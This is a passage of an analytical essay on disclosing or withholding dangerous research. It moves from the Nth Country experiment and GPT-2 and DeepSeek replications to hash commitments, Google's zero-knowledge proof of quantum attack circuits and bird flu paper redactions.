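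The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to communicate in writing with the committee that supervised them, because managers feared that experienced weapons designers would otherwise give the answers away through their facial expressions. After about three years of combined work, the physicists had a detailed design for a plutonium bomb. They had chosen a harder type than the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, partly because it was more interesting. In their report, they acknowledged two advantages over the Manhattan Project's scientists: they could read everything published since 1945 on subjects such as explosives and reactors, and they knew that a bomb could be built.

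It is less clear that their design would have worked. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior colleague, told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But the government has blacked out most of the evidence. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, quotes a surviving passage from the laboratory's own critique, in which the laboratory judged the designers' confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. He suspects a yield of a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch. Frank did tell officials at the time that the experiment had succeeded, and that this fact was unclassified even though every detail of the design was secret.

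The experiment didn't test the next steps, which were making plutonium, casting explosives and machining the parts. The project estimated that making enough plutonium would require several hundred staff and a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working alongside others and can't fully write down. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would transfer less understanding than most people imagined. The three physicists were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, so the experiment is weak evidence of what ordinary ones could do.

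Tacit knowledge protects AI methods too, since choosing training data and noticing early that an experiment is going wrong both take practice. But it protects them less, because anyone with enough computing power can run a finished program without the skill to write it.

### GPT-2 and an undergraduate in Germany

In February 2019, OpenAI tried to contain part of a discovery. It announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, and described how it worked, but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger ones, including the best, with 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce fake news and reviews. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, says that releasing the versions gradually gave the company time to study the risks.

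Other people soon trained their own versions. Shevlane interviewed several of them for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany and later the chief executive of Conjecture, announced that he had reproduced OpenAI's largest model and intended to release it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and had never used the necessary software. He estimated that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80%" of what he needed. He had to write the remaining code, which loaded the data and ran the training, and collect the data himself. The computing power would have cost about $43,000, but Google provided it free.

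Leahy's model turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, who had built a similar model at the University of Washington, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but hadn't used enough data. A researcher at MIRI persuaded Leahy not to release his model. The researcher conceded that it would do little harm, but argued that AI researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's caution before anyone built something really dangerous.

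In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights that performed nearly as well as the original. In September a team at Salesforce released a slightly larger model. OpenAI published its largest version in November, and one of its employees told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Withholding the weights had therefore kept an equivalent model from the public for about six months. By the November release, OpenAI had seen little of the misuse it feared.

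OpenAI's caution also attracted some of the people who might reproduce GPT-2. Leahy said it had made the model mysterious and scary, so reproducing it seemed cool. Companies that made chips had a financial reason to help. Google wanted researchers to train large models on its own type of chip, and the Brown students also used its free computing power. Nvidia, which sells competing chips, published code for training a model with 8.3 billion weights, but not the weights themselves. A laboratory with a secret training method should expect its chip suppliers to help others rediscover it, because every team that tries will need chips.

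### o1 and DeepSeek

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it withheld the method as well as the weights. By then outsiders had been reading about Q* and Strawberry for months. The model worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that earn a reward. It also said that o1's results improved with more training and with more time to work on each problem. It didn't say what it had rewarded or how, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to make copying harder.

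In November 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek let the public try a model similar to OpenAI's o1. On 20 January 2025 it released the weights of a finished version, R1, with a paper describing its training. DeepSeek reported that R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. An open rival had taken four months to appear, even though OpenAI had disclosed less about o1 than about GPT-2.

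DeepSeek had to work out for itself what to reward. Its paper describes a surprisingly simple method for most of the reasoning training, which was to give the model problems whose answers a program could check and reward correct answers. The company reported that two more elaborate approaches, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, had not worked well. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on something of that kind. By publishing these results, DeepSeek told everyone else which ideas were worth trying.

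The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with openly available weights matched the best closed models about three months later on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and most of the leading Chinese models were open. Although the two estimates compare different groups of models, both put the average lag at less than a year.

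Neither figure measures how long a secret lasts. Epoch counts from the release of the closed model, but a company may have made the discovery behind it much earlier. The first reports about Q* appeared in November 2023, 14 months before R1, so OpenAI may have kept the most important ideas to itself for at least that long. An open model can also reach the same score with a different method, in which case the closed company's method is still secret. But competitors who publish nothing may have rediscovered that method well before any open model appeared. And a method that never goes into a product has no release date to count from.

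### How much it helps to know that something works

Bostrom argues that a team will persist for longer once it knows somebody else has succeeded. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team starts with a 30 per cent belief that a cheaper method exists, and that if it does, each month of work has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. After six months without success, the team should put the chance that the method exists at about 19 per cent. Its chance of success in the next month is then about 2 per cent, and its managers may well give up. If a rival then announces that the method exists, that chance rises to 10 per cent, about five times as high, even though the team has learned nothing about how the method works.

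Ellis's case shows how much doubt can hold people back. Nobody had seriously asked the question for years, but once he did, he needed only minutes for his proof. GCHQ then took nearly four years to find a practical cipher, while outsiders took ten months after Diffie and Hellman announced the idea in public. Both groups knew that what they were looking for was possible, so the difference probably has more to do with how many people were looking and how good they were at number theory.

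The effect of revealing that something is possible is hard to separate from other influences. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a weakened DES at a conference in 1989 without explaining it, and Murphy published the technique a year later. The demonstration may have encouraged Murphy, but he could equally have been building on den Boer's 1988 paper. Similarly, DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning. But DeepSeek had published the main learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so it was already working in that direction. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the answers of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has said that it didn't do so deliberately, although the web pages it used may have included text written by such models.

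To measure the effect properly, somebody would have to give two equally good teams the same problem and tell only one of them that it had a solution. The Nth Country Experiment had no uninformed team for comparison. Its designers said that knowing a solution existed was an advantage, but they couldn't say how many months it had saved them.

The effect should at least be largest for results that would surprise most experts, as Ellis's would have. If a laboratory admitted to a fiftyfold saving, rivals who had hoped for a twofold saving would start looking for a different kind of method.

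### Who benefits from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to decide when withholding research reduces misuse. Publishing a discovery helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have got it anyway. A world-class laboratory may soon make the same discovery itself, and a person with no training can't use a technical paper. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

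Who benefits from a publication depends on what the laboratory publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps very capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model. Shevlane and Dafoe don't discuss disclosing only that an approach works, but their reasoning suggests that this would help only the most capable groups, since no one else could turn it into a result. In that case, deniability mainly protects a laboratory's secrets from other leading laboratories and well-funded governments. Guarding code and weights matters far more against a small criminal group.

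Withholding information can also hurt defenders. Reporting a software flaw lets the manufacturer repair it, often within weeks, and send the repair to every user. By contrast, in the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will, on balance, weaken security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They expect some defence will often be possible, but misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits, which are usually harder to change than software. In one of their examples, a criminal imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This is difficult to prevent because people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Publishing a method for breaking into computer networks would have mixed effects.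 Defenders could use it to find and repair flaws, but many would take longer to install the repairs than attackers would take to exploit the flaws.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what they would want the whole field to do. In 1939, Joliot's group decided to publish partly because it expected others to break any agreement not to publish. If every group reasons like that, each has an excuse for publishing, and the prediction comes true. But a laboratory that ignores what its rivals are likely to do will overestimate how long its silence can delay them.

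For the laboratory in the example, whether rivals keep the method secret could matter more than how quickly they find it. Suppose three competitors find the fifty-times-cheaper method within a year and all keep it private. The small groups that couldn't have discovered it still don't have it, so the laboratory's silence has mostly achieved its purpose. If one competitor publishes the recipe, as DeepSeek did, those groups get it at once, however well the other laboratories have kept the secret.

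## Proving that a dangerous result exists without showing it

A laboratory that expects competitors to find its method within a year may warn people about the method instead of hiding its existence. Anyone who runs a computer network would want to know that breaking into it is about to become fifty times cheaper. But a laboratory that announces a danger and withholds the evidence sounds much like a company advertising its product, so readers have good reason to doubt it. Cryptography offers two partial remedies. With a hash commitment, the laboratory publishes a short code computed from a hidden document, and anyone can use it to check that the document hasn't changed when it is released. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people now that a hidden object has a stated property.

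### A fingerprint for a hidden document

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, the hash. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash, or to find a second document with the same hash. The laboratory could write a report on its method in May and publish only the hash. If it releases the report two years later, anyone can run the text through the same function. If the hashes match, the laboratory had exactly this text in May.

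Until the laboratory releases the report, the hash doesn't prove what the report contains or whether it is correct. The laboratory could also cheat by publishing hashes of two reports, one claiming that the method works and one that it doesn't, and later releasing whichever turned out to be right. Outsiders can catch this only if they keep count of the hashes that the laboratory never explains. If a report consisted only of a short sentence such as "We can cut the cost fiftyfold", a rival could hash a few thousand likely sentences and look for a match. To prevent this, the laboratory should add random characters to the report before hashing it.

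A laboratory can publish a commitment to a dangerous result without revealing that the result exists. If it published a hash every Friday, and hashed a page of random characters whenever it had nothing to record, nobody could tell from that week's hash whether it had found anything. The laboratory could still prove later when it had made a discovery. A hash would have let the physicists of 1939 establish who had been first without showing a journal editor the paper.

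### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic used hashes on a large scale in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose existence it had accidentally revealed in March, and said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It described a few that had already been fixed, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. But Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, and describing those would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes for many of them in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and promised to release the details once the flaws were fixed.

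Outsiders therefore had little to check. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small technology site, complained that every claim about Mythos rested on Anthropic's own documents and a handful of statements from its partners. Digital Watch noted that no independent technical authority had access to the model beforehand. The complaint was fair about the hashes, because nobody can judge the quality of a document from its hash. Experts could examine the few repaired flaws, but a few examples are weak support for a claim about thousands.

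Anthropic later put its findings in a public ledger, which it updates. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to software maintainers, according to Coopersmith's (2026) post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table gives Anthropic's (2026) published counts for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
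| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

The ledger had 7,349 entries, each a hash of one finding that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. The severity of the flaw is added once Anthropic has told the maintainers, and the name of the software only when the time allowed for a repair runs out. Until then, a reader can learn that a severe flaw exists without learning which software has it. In the terms used for the laboratory, Anthropic reveals the existence of a result first, and its subject and content much later.

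The ledger's rules guard against some kinds of cheating. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash and marks those it has withdrawn, so outsiders can count the claims it has dropped. Each hashed document gives the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it, so it is far too long to guess. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A sceptic should therefore count from the day the hash appeared in public.

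In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. Nobody outside the company could have noticed the duplicates from the hashes, because two descriptions of the same flaw have different hashes.

The better evidence so far has come from people who read the hidden documents. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic hired them and gave priority to the flaws it thought most serious, so the figure may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they haven't seen. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check and warns that some may be false. The firms agreed with Claude's severity rating in 88 per cent of cases, but confirmed only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. Someone who had trusted those critical ratings would have been wrong about nearly half of them,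 and valid hashes would not have revealed the errors.

VulnCheck, a security company, called the ledger a meaningful first step but thought the real test would come when 168 findings reached their 90-day deadline. By November the ledger's website listed dozens of public advisories, including one for a critical flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. These advisories are good evidence that many of the hidden findings were real, though the list doesn't show whether Anthropic met each deadline.

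### How a proof can reveal nothing else

A laboratory that wants people to believe it today needs a zero-knowledge proof. A simple game shows how such a proof can work. Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to convince her colour-blind friend Ben that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

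Modern software can do something similar for almost any computer program. The security company Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The owner of the numbers runs the program and obtains a small file. Anyone who checks the file can be sure that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. This works because each step a processor takes follows from the step before, so the software can turn a run into equations and prove that a solution exists. Proving every step takes far more computing than running the program.

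### What Google proved

In March 2026 Google used such a proof to announce a new result while withholding the details. Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A user's private key is a secret number, which software uses to calculate the matching public key, a point on a curve. Ordinary computers can't feasibly recover the private key from the public key, but a large quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one large enough, so people planning defences want to know how large it would have to be.

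In 2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a way to cut the resources needed for the attack about tenfold. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections, as he recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He thought it unlikely that quantum computers able to break this cryptography would exist within a few years, but put the chance above one in ten. If they did arrive that soon, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders. The eventual compromise was to publish the amount of resources the attack needs, with a zero-knowledge proof to support the figure.

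In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) measured how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates the attack needs. Logical qubits are reliable units of quantum memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. One version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design for minimising gates needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack. If it had done the first half of the work in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

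The proof covers one part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve. A circuit here is just a list of operations on qubits. Google proved that it had a circuit with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates that added points correctly in 9,024 tests, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates that did the same. The complete attack repeats this addition 28 times, and looks up some values in tables each time, so

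gates for the whole attack = 28 × (gates for one addition + 3 × 2¹⁶).

This gives about 81 million gates for the first circuit, safely below the 90 million Google announced, and about 64 million for the second, below the announced 70 million.

The tests had to be ones that Google couldn't rig. Its program therefore calculated the test points from the circuit itself, with a function much like a hash. Any change to the circuit would have produced 9,024 different tests, so Google could not choose easy ones. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of all inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

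0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

That probability is small enough to rule out trying billions of faulty circuits until one passes by chance. Google did not have to prove that its circuits never fail, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions are wrong. It also published a hash of each circuit, so it can't later claim that it meant a different one.

The proof still requires readers to take a good deal on trust. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof covers neither the rest of the attack nor the way errors add up over 28 additions. The accumulated errors probably matter little. If each addition went wrong for 1 per cent of inputs and the errors accumulated, about a quarter of the results would be wrong, and an attacker could run the computer again. The hardware is a larger uncertainty, because the figure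 of 500,000 physical qubits assumes that engineers can keep error rates as low in a huge machine as they have in small ones, which no proof about a circuit can establish.

### A forged proof

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's. It was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's software accepted it. The proof relied on bugs that Trail of Bits had found in the program that tested the circuits, not on a discovery in quantum computing.

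For each operation, the program used a code number twice, first to count the operation and then to carry it out. Google had switched off the check that these numbers were valid, presumably to save computing time. Certain invalid numbers made the program carry out an operation without counting it. The program also allowed an operation to use the same qubit as both input and output, which can erase the qubit in a way that real quantum circuits can't. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates and would not have worked on a quantum computer.

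Google repaired the program, and Trail of Bits said that the bugs didn't affect the scientific claims. But the forgery shows how much such a proof depends on ordinary programming. Trail of Bits forged a proof claiming zero gates, which no expert would believe, but it could have chosen any number. Until the repair, a reader could conclude only that Google either had the circuits or had cheated. Most people were confident that Google hadn't cheated, so the proof added less to its reputation than it first seemed to. An unknown company with the same proof would have deserved much less trust. The mistake was found because Google had published the testing program and explained it well. A laboratory that also kept its testing program secret would get no such help.

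### Two months to a match

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits and the code to build them. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) compares them with Google's. His circuits need about 1.5 per cent more qubits but fewer Toffoli gates, and they passed 10,000 random tests.

| Circuit for adding two points | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
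|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

The most demanding step in adding points is multiplying one number by another without using much extra memory. Earlier designs first calculated the inverse of a number, which is slow. Schrottenloher's circuit runs Euclid's method for finding common divisors and records the branch taken at each step in a compact list. It then replays the list on a second pair of numbers, which carries out the multiplication directly. He credits the idea to an earlier paper, which had used it for a different kind of arithmetic.

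Google's own team had published that technique in a paper about another quantum algorithm. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) dates that paper to October 2025, about five months before the proof. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier work, and that he hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Google withheld the circuits, but it could not have withdrawn the idea behind them, because quantum programmers build many kinds of circuits from the same few components, and an improvement to one circuit helps with the others.

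It is hard to tell how much the announcement helped Schrottenloher. It gave him figures to aim at and the overall plan of the attack, which he says is explicit in Google's paper. But he was already an expert who had recently helped design another circuit for the same problem, which used very few qubits and a huge number of gates. A Chinese team published its own improvements only days after Google's announcement, so its work must have started earlier. Schrottenloher might well have found his circuits in 2026 even if Google had published nothing.

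The announcement did attract other people, and Gidney mentions that it led directly to an open contest to design better circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which more than a hundred people worked on the problem with the help of AI programs and shared what they found. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's, for a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest set a slightly easier task, but a circuit adapted to the real attack still used fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the paper that withheld the circuits and the one about the contest.

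The contest moved quickly because a computer could check every entry. An AI program could change a circuit, test it, keep the change if the score improved, and repeat. Google's proof had relied on the same kind of automatic test, so the results that are easiest to prove this way without revealing them may also be among the easiest to rediscover.

### Gidney's objections

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney congratulated him and argued against repeating the experiment. He gave three reasons that would apply even if Google's earlier papers had not contained the main idea. First, refusing to share a solution draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. Second, knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it, as with the cost of training AI. Third,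 criminals and spies can learn from a proof whom to threaten. He wrote that if quantum computers already existed, it would be "idiotic" to prove that you alone knew how to make attacks much more efficient.

He concluded, "We should just publish openly." His view deserves weight because he had designed the hidden circuits and enjoyed making the proof. His objections also apply to an AI laboratory, with some changes. A competitor would not need to threaten anyone, since it could offer the researchers jobs. Thousands of people are already looking for improvements in AI, so publicity can't multiply their number by a hundred, but it could still move many of them to the same problem.

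The case is weaker evidence about secrets that are well contained. Google was hiding the details of a design whose central idea was already in print, in a field where a few experts read everything the others write. A laboratory whose result depended on years of private experiments might keep it secret for longer after publishing a proof. Gidney's argument about attention would still apply, but researchers drawn to the problem would have less published work to build on.

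### What the delay was worth

Babbush and colleagues feared that attackers could use a detailed design, but also that people would put off replacing their cryptography if they overestimated the resources needed to break it. Publishing only the resource estimate seemed to address both dangers. Google added the proof because an exaggerated claim can make a currency's holders panic, which does some of the harm of a real attack. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had consulted the American government, and they urged other research teams to follow Google's approach.

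They compared this to the usual embargo on software flaws, but replacing vulnerable cryptography takes years. Google plans to finish replacing its own by 2029, and American guidance asks federal agencies to move the digital signatures in their sensitive systems by 2031. Two months is about 6 per cent of the time between Google's announcement and the start of 2029. Hiding the circuits in April and May prevented no thefts during those months, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the attack. The secret would have protected people only if it had lasted until such a machine existed.

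Defenders benefited from the announcement, but mostly from the figures, which Google would have published anyway. Symbolic Software advised its clients to design all new systems to resist quantum computers. It reasoned that moving too early would waste some money, while moving too late could permanently expose keys and private messages. But it disliked relying on a circuit that outsiders could not check for mistakes, and it asked other teams to reproduce the result, which Schrottenloher's paper did. Ivezic argues that the paper gave security teams a design they could test themselves, which they had needed from Google in March.

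A two-month delay could matter much more for a flaw in OpenSSL, because a criminal could use the flaw on the day it became public, while OpenSSL's maintainers might repair it within weeks. Anthropic's hashes have an advantage over Google's proof here, because they don't reveal to a rival or a criminal what to look for. For the same reason, they give the public almost nothing to believe until the details are published.

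### What no proof can show

These tools can help an organisation show that it has a dangerous result, but not that it lacks one. Google needed only one circuit, which it could feed into a testing program. A laboratory that hasn't found a cheap way to produce hacking tools has nothing to feed in. It could publish hashes of all the files on its computers and, in principle, prove that none of them contains a particular method. But it could not prove that it had included every file, or that its researchers hadn't memorised the method.

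An innocent laboratory therefore can't use a proof to end a false rumour. Outsiders also can't infer much from the lack of a proof, because a laboratory that wants to hide a dangerous result would never publish one. A proof is useful only to an organisation that has decided to give up deniability. After Google published its proof, nobody could still think there was only a 10 per cent chance that it had better circuits.

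The other limit is that somebody has to state the claim exactly enough for a computer to test. Adding points on a curve suits this well, because the correct answers are easy to calculate and the resources used can be counted. Many software flaws would suit it too, since a program can check whether a given input makes another program crash. Babbush and colleagues mention earlier researchers who had tried zero-knowledge proofs on flaws that were already public. But a more exact claim also reveals more about its subject. A proof about a new flaw would normally have to name the software, which would tell attackers where to look.

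The laboratory with the cheaper training method would face a severe form of this problem. It might try to prove that a certain amount of computing had produced a model that could break into a test network. Anyone who read that claim would learn what the laboratory had been working on and how far it had got, which is most of what a rival would want to know before assigning engineers. The proof would also take an extraordinary amount of computing. Google's program ran for billions of processor steps, all of which a proof had to cover, and training a leading AI model takes vastly more steps than that.

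Other important results would give a computer nothing to test. A researcher may realise that one unusual kind of training data matters more than the rest, long before there is a finished model to confirm it. Whether a method is dangerous is even harder for a program to check, because it depends on who would use the method, what they would attack and how quickly others could respond. Google could prove how many gates its circuits needed, but it had to argue that the number was alarming. A laboratory that wants people to accept its view of a risk will also have to argue for it, or let outside evaluators see the evidence.

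## Dangerous results in biology: announced, redacted or hidden

Biologists have had to decide what to tell outsiders about dangerous results, and have made very different choices. An American advisory board tried to remove the details from two finished papers on bird flu. A team in California announced a new toxin but withheld its genetic sequence. The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme. In 2024, a group of scientists warned publicly of a danger that nobody had yet created.

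| Case | Who decided | What they withheld | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | An advisory board, with two journals | Methods and data | The board reversed itself and the journals published |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The discoverers | The genetic sequence | Later tests found that existing antitoxins worked |
| Soviet weapons programme, from 1974 | The Soviet leadership | Everything, including the subject | A defector exposed its scale in 1989 |
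| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | No recipe, since nobody had one | Researchers gave up the goal, as far as anyone knows |

### Two papers on bird flu

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people, but it kills many of those it infects. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virus did not spread easily between people, and experts disagreed about whether it ever could. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

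Neither team had hidden its subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had commissioned and funded the work after convening an expert panel in 2006. A member of that panel recalled that it had thought hard about laboratory accidents but concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In September 2011 Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta, "although not in complete detail", as he and his colleagues put it. So he had disclosed that the result existed, and chosen what to leave out, before any official asked him to withhold anything.

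The manuscripts then went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the American government had set up after the anthrax letters of 2001. The board could only advise. On 12 October eight of its members received the papers by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions, so that everyone would know H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never asked for such a restriction before.

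By then many people knew at least part of the answer. The board's chairman, Paul Keim, conceded that Dutch scientists had already discussed the work at public forums (Sheridan and Santini, 2011, *Controversial 'bird flu' edits move ahead*). The board had 22 voting members and about two dozen non-voting members and advisers, so its own review involved more people than the 30 in Conjecture's calculation. Journal staff and the researchers' collaborators added to that number. Holtcamp (2012) observes in *One Study, Two Paths* that it is virtually impossible to control the worldwide spread of a manuscript once it is written.

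Other laboratories might also have reached the result on their own. Fouchier and colleagues said they had used only published methods and that other virologists could do similar experiments without seeing the paper. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that, while the board was deliberating, it learned of further work on the same question that was close to publication.

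Fouchier also argued that recreating the virus would take highly skilled people, a very large team and specialised facilities. If both of his arguments were right, the details hardly mattered, because anyone able to use them could have worked them out. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had disliked the idea of redaction until the expert analysis persuaded him that the work was too easy to repeat. In effect, the two men disagreed about how many people could follow the methods but not devise them, though nobody had counted them. Shevlane and Dafoe later called this group the Goldilocks zone.

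### Why redaction failed

The board's plan depended on sending the details to everyone with a legitimate need for them, which was a large group. Fouchier and colleagues wanted it to include the health services of 16 countries and territories where the virus had recently infected people or animals, as well as international reference laboratories, vaccine makers and other H5N1 researchers. If each of the 16 health services had told only 20 people, 320 would have held the details. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them did would be about 4 per cent.

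No system existed for sharing the redacted details. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar case about five years earlier and told the board that the government would need one. Keim said that designing it was "not our job". In March 2012 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick solution. Selective release could also damage a recent international agreement on sharing flu samples. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, whose farmers had suffered badly from H5N1, thought the proposal to redact meant that information would be withheld from them.

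The board now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It also had new information from a closed meeting in Geneva in February, where the researchers had explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets. Not everyone had understood this from Fouchier's ominous talk in Malta. On 30 March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and the minority judged that Fouchier's would. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp the more practical reason that "they couldn't make redaction work" and no agency was willing to take it on.

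Michael Osterholm, another board member, complained in a letter that at the closed March meeting Fouchier had mentioned a further result, which Osterholm thought the board would have to review next. Within days somebody leaked the letter to *Science* and *Nature*, and readers who could not have followed the virology learned that there was another worrying result.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government held Fouchier's back for a while under its export-control laws, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) describes. *Science* published it in June, so the details stayed out of print for about nine months after the Malta talk.

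Pausing the research itself was easier. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. American officials also began to review such projects before funding them. Under a 2013 framework, the health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if it expected the researchers to share the results broadly. This was meant to keep the department from funding projects whose results would need to be hidden.

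### A toxin that few could test

Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and scientists sort them into types by which antitoxins neutralise them. In October 2013 researchers at California's public health department reported a toxin from a sick baby that seemed to belong to a new type, the first in about four decades. In the team's tests, neither the standard antitoxins nor a broad mixture developed for the US Army neutralised it, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review. The team published the discovery but not the toxin's genetic sequence, which it meant to withhold until a treatment existed.

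Other researchers later found that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin, as *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* recounts. The toxin's gene closely resembled parts of two familiar types, so many scientists came to treat it as a hybrid and dropped the original name. A treatable toxin is a smaller emergency than an untreatable one, but there was still reason for the first report's alarm, because the antitoxins worked much less efficiently against this toxin than against the familiar ones.

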